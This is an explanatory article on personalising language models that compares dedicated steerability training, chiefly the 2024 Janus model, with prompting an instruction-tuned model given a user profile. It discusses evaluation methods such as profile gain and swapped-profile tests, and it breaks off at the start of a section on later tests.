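# Does dedicated steerability training beat prompting an ordinary instruction-tuned model?

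## Two ways to make a language model follow a user's profile

Steerability is the degree to which people can direct a language model's behaviour. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the technical report on Meta's open models, ties the term to meeting the specifications of developers and users. One use of steerability is personalisation, in which a model follows a written profile of what a user values in an answer. Developers can train a model on many thousands of these profiles until it follows new ones, or they can put a profile in the prompt of an ordinary instruction-tuned model and rely on its general ability to follow instructions.

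A small programming request shows what is at stake. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, use the case of someone who wants a Python function that takes two strings and returns a boolean value indicating which one is longer. Suppose one user's description reads "I started programming last month; explain each step and why it works", and another's reads "I write Python for a living; give me the code and nothing else". The professional should get this:

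```
def is_longer(a, b):
    return len(a) > len(b)
```

The beginner should get the same two lines with an explanation that `len` counts the characters in a string, that `>` compares the two counts and gives True or False, and that the function returns False when the strings are equally long, which a newcomer might not expect. Both users would be worse off with each other's answers, but a test of correctness alone would score the two answers the same because neither contains a mistake.

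Xie, Wu and colleagues also contrast experts with beginners in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025). They add that the same person may want different things on different occasions. For example, a professional may well want a long explanation when learning a new language.

### The terms

A pretrained model has only learned to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. Given the string question, it might answer, or it might continue with more questions like those on programming forums. An instruction-tuned model is a pretrained model that developers have trained further to respond to requests as a general assistant. "Base model" can refer to either kind, because it just means the model that a round of training starts from.

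A system message contains instructions, placed before the conversation, for how the model should behave. The product's developer usually writes it, and the user often never sees it. A profile describes in ordinary language what a user values or how they want to be answered, and it usually goes in the system message. The profile can be a single sentence, like the one in *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (2025) about a logical thinker who prefers step-by-step breakdowns, or a full paragraph.

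In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers show a model requests with good example answers and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make those answers more likely. In direct preference optimization (DPO), they mark one of two answers to the same request as preferred. Training then raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, using a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference.

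A judge model is a language model used to grade other models' answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. It may score each answer separately, often from 1 to 5, or compare two answers and pick the better one. The win rate is the share of these pairwise comparisons that a model wins, whether the judge is a model or a person. A model that wins 45 comparisons out of 100, ties 25 and loses 30 has a win rate of 45%, or 70% if ties count as wins. Lee and colleagues use a "tie+win" rate, which adds only those ties in which both answers were good.

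### The two procedures

Xie and colleagues write the goal of personalisation as a single formula. Let x be a request, y an answer and u a user, and let r(x, y, u) measure how well the answer satisfies that user. The best policy for the user, meaning the best rule for turning requests into answers, is then

$$\pi_u^* = \arg\max_{\pi_u}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_u(\cdot \mid x, u)}\,[\,r(x, y, u)\,]$$

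In words, it is the rule whose answers please this user most, on average, across incoming requests. Both methods are meant to produce this rule.

Dedicated steerability training begins with a collection of requests. Lee and colleagues, whose model Janus is an early example of the approach, took about 66,000 from five existing datasets. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo write three different sets of preferences for each request. Without further guidance, it tended to produce irrelevant preferences, such as one about nutrition for a maths problem about apples, and it sometimes gave away the solutions to coding problems. So the researchers fixed four headings (style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness), wrote 107 values under them by hand as seeds, and asked for one preference under each heading.

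GPT-4 Turbo then turned each set into a system message about a paragraph long and wrote an answer to fit it. This produced the data needed for SFT, roughly 197,000 combinations of profile, request and answer.

The DPO data required no extra writing. For each profile, the preferred answer was the one written for it, and the rejected answer was one written for a different profile attached to the same request. In the string example, the bare two-line function would be preferred under the professional's profile and rejected under the beginner's. Since both answers may be sound, the pair trains the model to match its answer to the profile.

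The last step is to test the model on profiles it has not seen, 921 in this case, because a good score on the training profiles could come from memorization.

Dedicated steerability training produces one model for all users. An older approach trains a separate model, or a separate small set of weights, for each user, but Xie and colleagues point out that a single user seldom produces enough feedback for this to work. After steerability training, a new user only has to supply new text.

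With prompting, someone writes the user's profile into the system message of a general assistant, and the user sends the request. The model's weights don't change, and a user whose wishes change can edit a few lines. The large consumer products already work roughly like this. *Offscript* (Clark, Bai and Mitra, 2025) lists custom instructions, a box where users describe themselves and the behaviour they want, as a feature of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. A review of the field, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), calls prompting efficient and popular.

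Both methods put the profile in the system message when the user asks a question. They differ only in whether the model has also been trained to follow profiles, so the usual label, "training versus prompting", is a little misleading. For the training, someone has to produce a large and varied set of profiles, which Xie and colleagues count among the main difficulties of the approach, and repeat the training whenever a better base model comes out. Prompting takes less work at the start, but a long profile takes up room in the model's input and adds computation to every request.

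### The case for training, and the objection to it

Lee and colleagues found that open models of the time, unlike proprietary ones, did not adapt to user preferences stated in the system message. They suspected this was because open models had mostly been trained with one generic system message, such as "You are a helpful assistant". The default messages they list make this plausible. Vicuna's described a chat between a curious human and an assistant that gives polite, detailed answers, and one Hermes model's promised it a $1,000 tip for keeping up a high-quality conversation. These messages contain nothing about the individual user, and a model that sees the same message before every conversation can't learn how its answers should change when the message does. Lee and colleagues therefore proposed training on many different system messages.

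This hypothesis attributed the failure of open models to a gap in their training data at the time. Proprietary models could already follow a user's profile, which suggested that the failure might not be permanent. If ordinary assistant training filled the gap, it would remove much of the reason for dedicated steerability training.

Meta did some of this in the same year. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, annotators designed a range of system messages, talked with the model, and judged whether it followed the message throughout the conversation. Meta then used these judgements in both SFT and DPO. The published example is effectively a user profile: it sets up a meal-planning assistant for a family of two adults, three teenagers and two preschoolers, with quick weekday meals, attention to the budget, and substitutes for anything the family dislikes. An "ordinary" instruction-tuned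 model may therefore already have had a fair amount of steerability training, in which case the comparison is between less and more of it.

A stronger version of the objection is that a profile is an instruction, because "explain each step" means the same thing in a system message as in the request. If so, a model that follows instructions well should also follow profiles well without special training.

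The Janus data give this some support. Lee and colleagues noticed that many of the requests they collected already contained something like a profile, for instance "Think like you are answering to a five year old." They wanted to supply the profiles themselves, so they filtered such requests out, which cut the pool from 100,000 to 65,653. The filter removed about a third of the requests, but it searched for phrases as common as "you are" and "imagine", so it surely caught many that had no profile, and the true share is lower. Still, the datasets that developers used for ordinary assistant training evidently contained many requests with profiles.

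However, a profile, unlike most instructions, has to stay in force. It applies to requests the user did not anticipate when writing it, and it can conflict with what the user asks for next. Clark and colleagues found such a conflict when they audited GPT-5 Chat, a 2025 OpenAI model, with custom instructions that real users had posted on Reddit. One user had set up a flag for concise answers, but when the auditing program asked for three paragraphs on a topic, the model wrote three paragraphs. It is hard to say whether that counts as a failure, and the human annotators also found such cases difficult to judge. Both annotators confirmed a violation in 22.2% of the conversations that the program flagged, and at least one did in 48.1%. The model failed more clearly on instructions with several modes, such as short answers to questions in parentheses and full answers to all others, which it often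 did not follow. So good instruction-following did not cover everything that users wrote, at least in that model. The audit did not test whether training on profiles would have fixed this.

The choice between the routes depends on three questions. The first is whether a model with dedicated steerability training follows profiles better than a current assistant that receives the profile as text. The second is whether any advantage will last into the next generation of base models. Those models may follow instructions better without extra effort, but ordinary assistant training may also reduce their steerability. The third is whether the scores can be trusted. In the Janus work, GPT-4 Turbo both wrote the training answers and served as the judge model, which is at least a reason to examine the scores closely.

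### Stated profiles and inferred preferences

Everything above relies on a written profile, but often nobody has written one. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *PersonaMem-v2* that most people treat chatbots as tools and reveal their preferences only in passing. For example, a user who asks for help wording an email may reveal in it what they like to eat. To personalise for this user, a system must first infer the preference and then act on it, and it can fail at either step.

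*PersonaFeedback* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) treats inferring a user's profile and following it as distinct abilities. In its experiment, models chose which of two answers to a question better suited a given user. They received either the user's full profile, snippets retrieved from the user's past material, or no information about the user. The full profile gave the best results throughout, while the snippets, surprisingly, did about as well as no information. In one case, a user from the cold northeast of China asked what to eat after skiing, and the retrieval step found notes on a fat-loss diet but not where the user lived. The results suggest that much of the difficulty lies in turning scattered traces into a usable description. Because the models only chose between answers, the experiment does not settle how well they would write one to fit a profile.

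Users can express preferences more or less directly. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025) distinguishes preferences that the user states in one sentence, preferences that show in which options the user accepts or rejects, and preferences that slip out during a longer conversation about something else. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses four levels: a direct statement, a mention in the middle of other talk, hints such as metaphors and rhetorical questions, and experiences reported over several sessions that reveal the preference only when put together. Scores fell as the expression became less direct, most steeply for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, apparently because the other models made little use of the preferences however the user expressed them. Guo and colleagues also remark that tests with a short conversation and a single preference resemble instruction-following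 more than personalisation. This criticism of those tests also supports the view that prompting should be enough when the profile is explicit.

Results on inferring a user's preferences do not carry over to following a profile the model has been given, or the other way round. Jiang and colleagues report that the leading models they tested reached only 37–48% accuracy on inferred preferences, while Qwen3-4B, a far smaller open model, reached 53% after reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards good answers. But this training rewarded the model for inferring preferences from long histories, and its practice questions were produced by the same process as the test questions. The result does not show whether the small model would do better than GPT-5 when both are given a profile. Similarly, the results for Janus do not show how well it infers preferences from earlier conversations,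 which Lee and colleagues put outside the scope of their work.

Some systems both infer a user's profile and follow it. In a second experiment, Jiang and colleagues trained the model to condense a user's history into a readable memory of about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words), in effect a profile, and to answer from that memory alone. The model was 55% accurate, slightly better than when it used the whole history. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, a language model infers a persona from the answers people preferred, and the researchers then train a model on the inferred personas. A single score for such a system combines how accurately it infers a profile with how well it follows one.

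A model that guesses a user's profile may also make up facts about the user. A stated profile largely avoids this risk, and the user who wrote it can reread and correct it. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) presents a benchmark for this risk with 150 simulated users, each with 15 attributes such as occupation, diet and living situation. The model learns only three facts about a user before doing personalised tasks, so most of what it could say about that person goes beyond the evidence.

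## What to measure and what to compare

The obvious test of steerability is to give a model a profile and a request, and have a judge model score how well the answer fits the profile. However, most profiles call for things that a good writer does anyway, such as getting the facts right and putting them in a sensible order. A model that writes better in general will therefore tend to score higher under every profile, including profiles it was not given, so a higher average score does not necessarily mean that a model follows profiles better.

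*APM* (Spohn, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) measured how a model's general writing ability affects its score for following a user description. Two Qwen3.5 models, one with 27 billion weights and one with 0.8 billion, answered 100 requests with no information about any user. A judge model then scored the answers against randomly chosen user descriptions. The small model scored 30% lower than the large one when the description was a set of attributes, and 16% lower when it was a synthetic persona. Neither model could have been following the descriptions, so the gap must reflect how well they write in general.

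A model can also score well because its default behaviour happens to suit the user. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) automated "vibe-testing", the informal practice of trying a model on one's own tasks and judging the answers by feel. They used short Python problems and invented four users, ranging from a beginning student to an advanced developer. In one condition, the models received the original problems with no hint of who was asking, and only the judges' instructions differed between users. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from the same company, in 3% of comparisons judged for the beginner and 91% of those judged for the developer. GPT-5.1 often gave little more than the solution, while the smaller model explained things like a tutor.

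When a language model rewrote the problems to include each user's wishes, GPT-5.1's win rate rose from 3% to 77% for the beginner and fell from 91% to 58% for the developer. Neutral rewordings barely changed the win rates, which were 6% and 93%. So a model whose default behaviour loses badly may still adapt well when the prompt states what the user wants.

An answer won outright if it alone passed the problem's tests. Otherwise, three language models compared the answers on seven qualities, such as clarity and fit with the user's workflow. Two of these judges, GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B, were also the models being compared. When only the third judge, Qwen3-14B, is counted, the win rates on the original problems are 7% and 88%, so the winning model still depends on the user. The results on the rewritten problems are less reliable, since the developer's figure drops from 58% to 40% and the other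 model wins.

Six graduate students also judged some answers, though not for this pair of models. They agreed with the judge models 89.5% of the time on the original problems but only 50% on the rewritten ones, where they agreed with each other 40% of the time. There were only 32 comparisons, eight of them with rewritten problems. The researchers had also filtered out very long answers and cases on which the judge models disagreed too much, so the 89.5% probably overstates how often the students and judge models agree.

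### Profile gain

Both problems have the same remedy, which is to compare each model with itself. Let Q be a model's average score for fitting a profile, over many requests and profiles. The profile gain of a model M is

$$G(M) = Q(M \text{ with profile}) - Q(M \text{ without profile})$$

The judge has to score both answers against the same profile, even though the model saw the profile for only one of them. Good general writing and a default style that happens to fit the profile raise both scores, so subtracting one score from the other largely removes their effect.

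A positive gain shows that the profile helped, but not that dedicated steerability training deserves the credit, because an ordinary assistant also improves when it reads a profile. That takes a matched control, a model with the same base and the same amount of training but no profiles in its training data. Ideally its examples use the same requests and come from the same source, and only the profiles and the tailoring of the answers are missing. The effect of training on steering is then

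$$G(\text{trained}) - G(\text{matched control})$$

Here is an invented example, with scores from 1 to 5:

| Model (invented scores) | Without profile | With profile | Profile gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on profiles | 4.0 | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Matched control | 3.4 | 4.0 | 0.6 |

With a profile, the trained model scores higher, 4.4 against 4.0, so it is the better choice for someone who just wants good answers. But it was already ahead by 0.6 without a profile, perhaps because training moved its default behaviour towards what most of the profiles specify. The effect of training on steering is therefore 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, which doesn't support a claim that training made the model better at following profiles.

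The maximum score limits how much each model can improve. The trained model started one point below it and made 40% of its possible gain, while the control started 1.6 points below and made just under 38%. By this measure the trained model is slightly ahead, so it is safest to publish all four scores along with the difference between the gains. If the four averages are independent and equally uncertain, the standard error of that difference is twice that of any one average, so a test large enough to rank two models may be too small to compare their gains.

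Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, introduced what they believe was the first benchmark of steerability through prompts. Profile gain is a simple measure related to theirs. They start with p, the distribution of a model's scores on a fixed set of prompts. A steering function σ alters the prompts, for instance by adding text to the system message, and scoring the new answers gives a second distribution, p<sub>σ</sub>. Prompt steerability is the degree to which a choice of σ can move p<sub>σ</sub> away from p.

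In the benchmark itself, the system message lists k statements as principles for the model to abide by, such as one about the importance of doing a thorough job. The model then has to say, yes or no, whether a new statement is something it would say. Miehling and colleagues ran this on six small open models from Meta, IBM and Microsoft, along 32 dimensions such as agreeableness and appetite for risk, and in both directions. The steerability index for the positive direction is

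$$\gamma_k^{+} = \frac{W(p, \hat{p}^{+}) - W(p_k, \hat{p}^{+})}{W(\hat{p}^{+}, \hat{p}^{-})}$$

Here p<sub>k</sub> is the distribution after k statements, and p̂⁺ and p̂⁻ are the distributions a model would produce if it always answered in the positive or the negative direction. W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If p̂⁺ and p̂⁻ sit at exactly 1 and 0, the index is the average probability of a positive answer after steering minus the average before. This is a profile gain on a scale from −1 to 1, where a negative value means the model moved the wrong way.

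Larger models moved further, and most models moved more easily in the negative direction. With one statement, Llama 3 8B shifted by an average of 0.22 towards the positive end and 0.56 towards the negative end. Miehling and colleagues attribute this difference partly to resistance to steering, but much of it could be the ceiling again, because the index divides by the whole scale rather than by the room a model has left to move. Llama 3 8B's published starting values average about 0.75 over the 32 dimensions, which leaves roughly three times as much room below as above. On agreeableness, it started at 0.978 and had almost no room to rise. The researchers also acknowledge that the yes/no format is a limitation, since a model that answers "yes" when asked if it values thoroughness may still write a careless response.

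A current assistant can also score low on overall quality and still benefit more than others from a profile of the user. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gave seven assistants 1,000 requests derived from real conversations, once with a user profile and once without. The researchers trained a model to judge the answers, using cases in which a real user had an answer regenerated and assuming that the later version suited the user better. They also divided users into five groups by how they give feedback. GPT-5.5 ranked sixth in overall quality, yet it was the only assistant whose answers improved with the profile in all five groups. Each of the others did worse with the profile in at least three. Across all users and assistants, the judge chose the answer written with the profile only 45.2% of the time.

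This doesn't mean that profiles are useless. The ones in this experiment described things like age, region, education and type of device, and it is hard to say how an answer should change because someone has an expensive phone. Length may matter too. GPT-5.5 was the only assistant that did not systematically shorten its answers when it had a profile, and the assistants that shortened their answers most also had the largest losses. A gain from adding a profile includes every change that the extra text causes, wanted or not. Human raters also saw little benefit in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, a 2026 study in which three annotators compared generic answers with answers written for known user attributes. The benefit was marginal even for recent models, and personalization made some open models' answers worse.

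Whether the judge sees the profile also affects the result. In the experiment by Hong and colleagues, the judge preferred the answer written without the profile 62.5% of the time when it could not see the profile and 54.8% of the time when it could, although the answers were the same.

### The swapped-profile test

A model can show profile gain by reacting to the presence of a profile while ignoring its contents. Spohn and colleagues told the larger Qwen model to write as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about the user. Its score against the random attribute descriptions rose from 4.87 to 5.48 out of 10. An instruction to be warm raised it to 5.56. So a model that had only learned to be warm and familiar whenever it received a profile could show a gain of more than half a point.

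The remedy is to score an answer written for profile A against profile B. If the model followed A, and B asks for something different, the answer should lose points. For the string function in the first example, the professional's bare two lines should do badly against the beginner's profile. It is best to swap in both directions. Let a<sub>A</sub> and a<sub>B</sub> be a model's answers to one request under the two profiles, and let q(a, P) be the score of answer a against profile P. The average loss from swapping is

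$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,q(a_A, A) + q(a_B, B) - q(a_A, B) - q(a_B, A)\,]$$

Each answer and each profile appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If one answer is better written, or one profile tends to get higher scores, the effect adds equally to the positive and negative terms and cancels. A model that gives both users the same answer gets exactly zero, however biased the judge is. The profiles need to conflict, though, because if both users want short answers, S will be small even for a model that follows their preferences perfectly.

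Spohn and colleagues built this kind of cancellation into their whole benchmark. They assign preferences to simulated users at random, so that each quality of an answer, such as being persuasive, is as likely to count against it as for it. Write p<sub>j</sub> for a user's preference for quality j, positive or negative, and J<sub>j</sub>(y) for the judge's rating of answer y on that quality. The reward is the sum of p<sub>j</sub>J<sub>j</sub>(y) over all the qualities. If the answer does not depend on the user, then

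$$\mathbb{E}[\,p_j J_j(y)\,] = \mathbb{E}[\,p_j\,]\;\mathbb{E}[\,J_j(y)\,] = 0$$

because p<sub>j</sub> averages zero. A model that ignores the user can therefore expect a reward of zero from any judge. When the researchers rescored the 100 requests on this principle, the large model, the small one, the one feigning familiarity and the warm one all landed within about 2% of the neutral midpoint. Actually telling a model the user's strongest preference, by contrast, raised the benchmark score by 1.93 points for Qwen-3.5-27B and by 1.00 for Llama 3.1 8B. The design only suits qualities that a reasonable user might want or not want. It works for persuasiveness but not for accuracy.

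A tester can also keep the target user fixed and swap the profile given to the model. *Less Is Personal* (2026) does this to several degrees, from replacing a user's records with similar ones from someone else to exchanging the whole profile. Closer matches make the test harder, since a random stranger's profile may differ in topic as well as taste. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) applies the same idea to models that predict a person's judgements from examples of their earlier ones. The person's own examples led to better predictions than other people's for 20 of 21 people on helpfulness and 15 of 21 on harmlessness.

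Hong and colleagues replaced the user profile shown to the judge with a scrambled one, which removed 57% of the 7.7-point shift that the true profile had produced. This supports their claim that the match between user and profile matters, but 43% of the shift remained even with the wrong profile.

### Four models to compare against

"Better than an ordinary model" can mean four different things, depending on the ordinary model:

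| Comparison model | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The same base model, without the training | Did this round of training change how well the model follows profiles? |
| Matched control | Did the profiles in the training data cause the change? |
| Instruction-tuned sibling (same pretrained model, its developer's own assistant training) | Would the ready-made assistant have done as well? |
| Strong general assistant | Would a user be better off prompting the best model available? |

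Every comparison model should receive the same profile in the same place, or the test measures the prompt as well.

If the base model is only pretrained, it may not answer the request, so almost any assistant training would improve on its score, with or without profiles. A base model that is already instruction-tuned makes the comparison more informative, but extra training on good answers, rather than the profiles, could still explain a higher score.

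Only the matched control isolates the effect of the profiles, but it requires training a second model that nobody intends to use. The instruction-tuned sibling needs no extra training and is a sensible choice for someone deciding whether to train at all. But it differs from the trained model in its data, its amount of training and often its methods, and its developer may have trained it on system messages much like profiles, as Meta did with Llama 3. Any of these differences could explain why the sibling does worse than the trained model. If it does better, there is little practical case for the training, even if a matched control would show that the profiles had some effect.

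In a comparison with a strong general assistant, the score with the profile matters more than the profile gain, because the user receives only the answer written with the profile. The assistant may be many times larger than the trained model, so losing to it is little evidence about the training method, though beating it would be impressive. The comparison should also include price, speed and privacy, since a small trained model that comes close to the assistant's score may still be the better choice for someone who has to run it on their own hardware.

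## A worked example: the Janus results of 2024

The best-known result in favour of dedicated steerability training comes from Janus, a model that Lee and colleagues trained to follow profiles in the system message. NeurIPS accepted the work in September 2024, according to the project's code repository, KAIST AI's *Janus* (2024). All the models involved are now several generations old, so the scores won't help anyone pick a model today. They are still useful for learning to read such results, because they cover all four kinds of comparison model, and whether Janus looks impressive or ordinary depends on the comparison.

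### The recipe and the test

Lee and colleagues built the roughly 197,000 profiles for Janus from a hierarchy of four broad headings, 18 subheadings such as tone and depth, and 107 handwritten values. GPT-4 Turbo used random samples of these values to write preferences for the about 66,000 requests, eventually producing more than 6,000 subheadings.

The base model was Mistral 7B v0.2, a pretrained model with 7 billion weights, so Janus learned to be an assistant and to follow profiles from the same examples. The system message went before the request in one block of text. Training took a day or two of GPU time, so producing the data was probably most of the work.

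For the test, the researchers took 315 requests from five existing benchmarks and had GPT-4 Turbo write three new profiles for each, with a reference answer and four scoring rubrics per profile. They kept 921 of the resulting 945 items.

KAIST AI prints one item in full. The request is for a plausible guess at what happened between two observations, that someone took a dog for a walk and that they later realised this was a bad idea in the rain. The profile describes a pet-care narrator who tells evocative stories, knows how dogs react to rain, and puts the animal's well-being first. The reference answer describes a sudden downpour and an unhappy dog in four paragraphs. The rubrics cover storytelling, knowledge of dogs, reasoning from the clues, and concern for the animal.

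This profile only makes sense for this one request. A real user's profile would also have to work for unrelated requests, such as a question about tax. GPT-4 Turbo was instructed to write preferences relevant to the request, so the benchmark measures how well a model follows a brief written for that request, not how well it applies a standing description to requests the user didn't anticipate.

The items also had flaws. Nine annotators checked them and judged 70% of the reference answers good. Another 23.7% answered the request but did not follow the system message, and the rest were poor. The annotators also faulted 22.8% of the rubrics. The researchers removed only 24 of the 945 items, so a fair number of the remaining reference answers, which represented a perfect score, probably didn't follow the system message.

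### The human comparison

Eight or nine Korean undergraduates (the paper gives both numbers) compared Janus's answers with those of three other models. For each comparison, the rater saw the profile, the request, the rubrics and the reference answer, then decided which answer was better, or whether both were good or both poor. There were 315 comparisons with each of the other models.

| Opponent | Janus better | Both good | Both poor | Opponent better | Janus tie+win |
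|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 36.8% | 38.4% | 12.4% | 12.4% | 75.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 47.0% | 25.4% | 8.2% | 19.4% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4 | 37.5% | 28.9% | 6.3% | 27.3% | 66.4% |

Lee and colleagues give the wins, losses and tie+win rates in their text, and the two kinds of tie can be worked out by subtraction. The tie+win rates, 66.4% for Janus and 56.2% for GPT-4, add up to more than 100% because a tie between two good answers counts for both sides.

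The paper's introduction gives different win rates of 74.8%, 70.8% and 57.9%, which match the share of wins after dropping all ties. Against GPT-4, for example, 37.5 / (37.5 + 27.3) = 57.9%.

The raters clearly preferred Janus to Mistral 7B Instruct, but its lead over GPT-4 is much less secure. That lead is 10.2 points, and with 315 comparisons the 95% margin of error would be about 9 points even if every comparison were independent. The comparisons were not fully independent, because so few people made all of them. Apparently, only one person judged each pair.

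It is also unclear which version of GPT-4 Janus beat. The introduction names GPT-4 Turbo, but the results section and its figure name GPT-4-0613, which dates from June 2023. This matters because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the training answers, and it would be remarkable for a 7-billion-weight model to beat the model it learned from. The older version seems more likely, because the more detailed results section names it, and because the judge model rated GPT-4 Turbo above Janus.

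The raters judged how well an answer suited an invented person rather than themselves, and they could see GPT-4 Turbo's reference answer. Janus had learned to write like GPT-4 Turbo, so its answers may have looked better for that reason alone.

### The judge's scores

GPT-4 Turbo was also the judge, scoring each answer from 1 to 5 on each of the four rubrics. The researchers averaged these scores over all items and three rounds of judging. Every model received the profile.

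| Comparison model | Score | Lead of Janus (4.17) | Lead of Janus with DPO (4.24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2, pretrained | 2.23 | +1.94 | +2.01 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 3.93 | +0.24 | +0.31 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4.10 | +0.07 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 4.10 | +0.07 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 4.35 | −0.18 | −0.11 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 4.39 | −0.22 | −0.15 |

Janus has a large lead over the pretrained model but, as usual with such a base, the lead is uninformative. Lee and colleagues report that Janus scores 38.8% higher than this base, which is the 1.94-point gap divided by the maximum score of 5. Relative to the base's own score of 2.23, the increase is 87%.

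The case for training looks strongest against Mistral 7B Instruct, the instruction-tuned version of the same base model, which scored 0.24 lower than Janus. Against Llama 3 8B Instruct, a general assistant that people could run on similar hardware, Janus led by only 0.07, nearly a tie. Janus was ahead on four of the five groups of requests and behind on the fifth, where it scored 4.01 and Llama scored 4.17. Llama 3 8B Instruct started from a better pretrained model, and Meta had trained its assistants on system messages, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the Janus profiles. It was still the comparison that mattered for someone choosing a small model in 2024.

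On these scores, someone who could run or rent a larger model had no reason to choose Janus. Llama 3 70B Instruct, which has ten times as many weights, beat both versions of Janus with only the profile in its prompt.

Some of the gaps are so small that errors in the paper matter. The introduction gives Janus a score of 4.24, which is the score of the version with DPO. More seriously, GPT-4-0613 scores 4.10 in one table, below both versions of Janus, and 4.27 in another, above both. If both figures are for the same model on the same test, scores can shift by 0.17 for reasons unrelated to the model, and a lead of 0.07 means very little. Alternatively, one of the figures may be mislabelled.

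GPT-4 Turbo both wrote the training answers and acted as judge, which could also have biased the scores towards Janus, although it rated Llama 3 70B Instruct above itself.

### Where the gain came from

The most useful experiment in the paper is an ablation, which removes parts of a training method to see what each contributes. Lee and colleagues kept the same requests but replaced each request's three profiles with stock "helpful assistant" system messages, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote new, generic answers. A model trained on these answers, which is close to a matched control, scored 3.88.

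An intermediate version of the model, trained on the tailored answers but not the system messages they were tailored to, scored 4.01. Janus, which was trained on both, scored 4.17.

| Training data | Score | Added by this step | Share of total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained base) | 2.23 | | |
| Generic answers | 3.88 | 1.65 | 85% |
| Tailored answers, no system messages | 4.01 | 0.13 | 7% |
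| Tailored answers with system messages | 4.17 | 0.16 | 8% |

So 85% of the improvement over the base came from ordinary assistant training on GPT-4 Turbo's answers. The generic version scored 3.88, close to Mistral 7B Instruct's 3.93, which suggests that this data was about as good as Mistral's own for training a general assistant.

The remaining 0.29 is the combined effect of the profiles and the tailoring, and it splits almost in half. The intermediate model was trained without profiles, so it cannot have learned to follow them. Its training data contained three different answers to the same request, with nothing to show why they differed, so it could only learn some mixture of them. Its extra 0.13 must therefore come from something the tailored answers had in common, perhaps more detail or a more vivid style.

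That leaves 0.16 for seeing the profiles in training. This may be slightly too high, because the intermediate model hadn't practiced with a paragraph of instructions before a request, which may have lowered its score. However, adding stock system messages to the generic training data slightly lowered the score on this benchmark, so practice with just any text in that position doesn't seem to help. The 0.16 is probably a reasonable estimate, but it is no larger than the unexplained difference between GPT-4-0613's two scores.

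A version trained on a third of the collection, with one profile per request instead of three, scored 4.14, so tripling the data added only 0.03. Applying DPO to this version raised its score by 0.10, to 4.24. Because the answers in each DPO pair differed mainly in which profile they fitted, DPO trains profile-following more directly than the other steps.

The researchers also trained a reward model, which scores answers so that a system can write many and keep the best. Picking the best of 64 answers brought the DPO version's score to 4.31, still below GPT-4 Turbo's. During development, they found that a reward model could learn to favour answers that just paraphrased the system message, which they prevented by also training it on general helpfulness data. This shows that a measure of fit can easily reward an answer for repeating the profile back to the user.

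### Janus without a profile

The scores so far are for models that were given the profile. Lee and colleagues also ran the test with no system message. Janus and a proprietary model did only slightly worse without it, but Mistral 7B Instruct did much worse. The proprietary model scored highest both with and without the profile.

The profile improved Janus's score only slightly, but it greatly improved the score of Mistral 7B Instruct, which had no steerability training. The researchers see this as a strength because Janus gives good answers with or without a profile, and for users it is one. But it fits poorly with the claim that training made the model better at following profiles. With the profile, Janus led Mistral by 0.24 points. If Mistral lost more when the profile was removed, Janus's lead must have been even larger without one, so better default behaviour could account for the whole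 lead. The comparison is complicated by the 5-point maximum, which left Janus less room to improve.

The dog-in-the-rain example shows how a model can fit a profile it has never seen. A thorough answer to that request will mention how dogs react to rain, reason from the two observations and show some concern for the animal, which covers three of the four rubrics. Only the storytelling rubric really depends on the profile. When someone writes a profile to suit a request, a model can guess much of the profile from the request.

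Janus also did well on ordinary benchmarks that contain no profiles. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo, its length-corrected win rate was 26.9%, against 22.9% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and 17.1% for Mistral 7B Instruct. Following profiles can't explain this result, so the training evidently improved the model's general writing, or at least made the judge more likely to pick its answers.

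That taste included a preference for longer answers. On AlpacaEval, Janus won 27.8% of its comparisons and GPT-4-0613 won 15.8% before the scores were corrected for length. After the correction, Janus's rate was almost the same, at 26.9%, but the rate for GPT-4-0613, which tended to give short answers, rose to 30.2%. The profile benchmark's scoring did not correct for length.

In one of the paper's examples, the models were asked whether sunlight filling the room caused the curtains to open or the reverse. GPT-4-0613 answered correctly in about 50 words. Janus took about 190 and explained that curtains usually hang in front of windows and block light when closed. The profile called for a "straightforward, logic-based approach" but also for deeper explanations, so either length is defensible. Lee and colleagues present the pair as evidence that Janus adheres better to the profile. Janus could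 also be brief when the task required it. In KAIST AI's sample code, it produces a single headline when given a profile for a writer of financial headlines.

The paper's best evidence that Janus responded to profiles comes from comparing its answers to the same request under different profiles. The researchers measured how much wording these answers shared, and Janus's answers overlapped least among the three models compared. Some of this variation may be chance, because the models picked their words partly at random and would have varied their answers under a single profile too. Each test request has three profiles, so a swapped-profile test would need no new answers, only a judge to score each answer against the other two profiles.

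### Later tests

An outside test of Janus was less favourable. Okite, Deng and colleagues (*Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, 2025) started with the multiple-choice questions that each model answered correctly when given no user preference. They then added a relevant preference, such as one for concise answers, and counted how often the model ignored it or got the question wrong.

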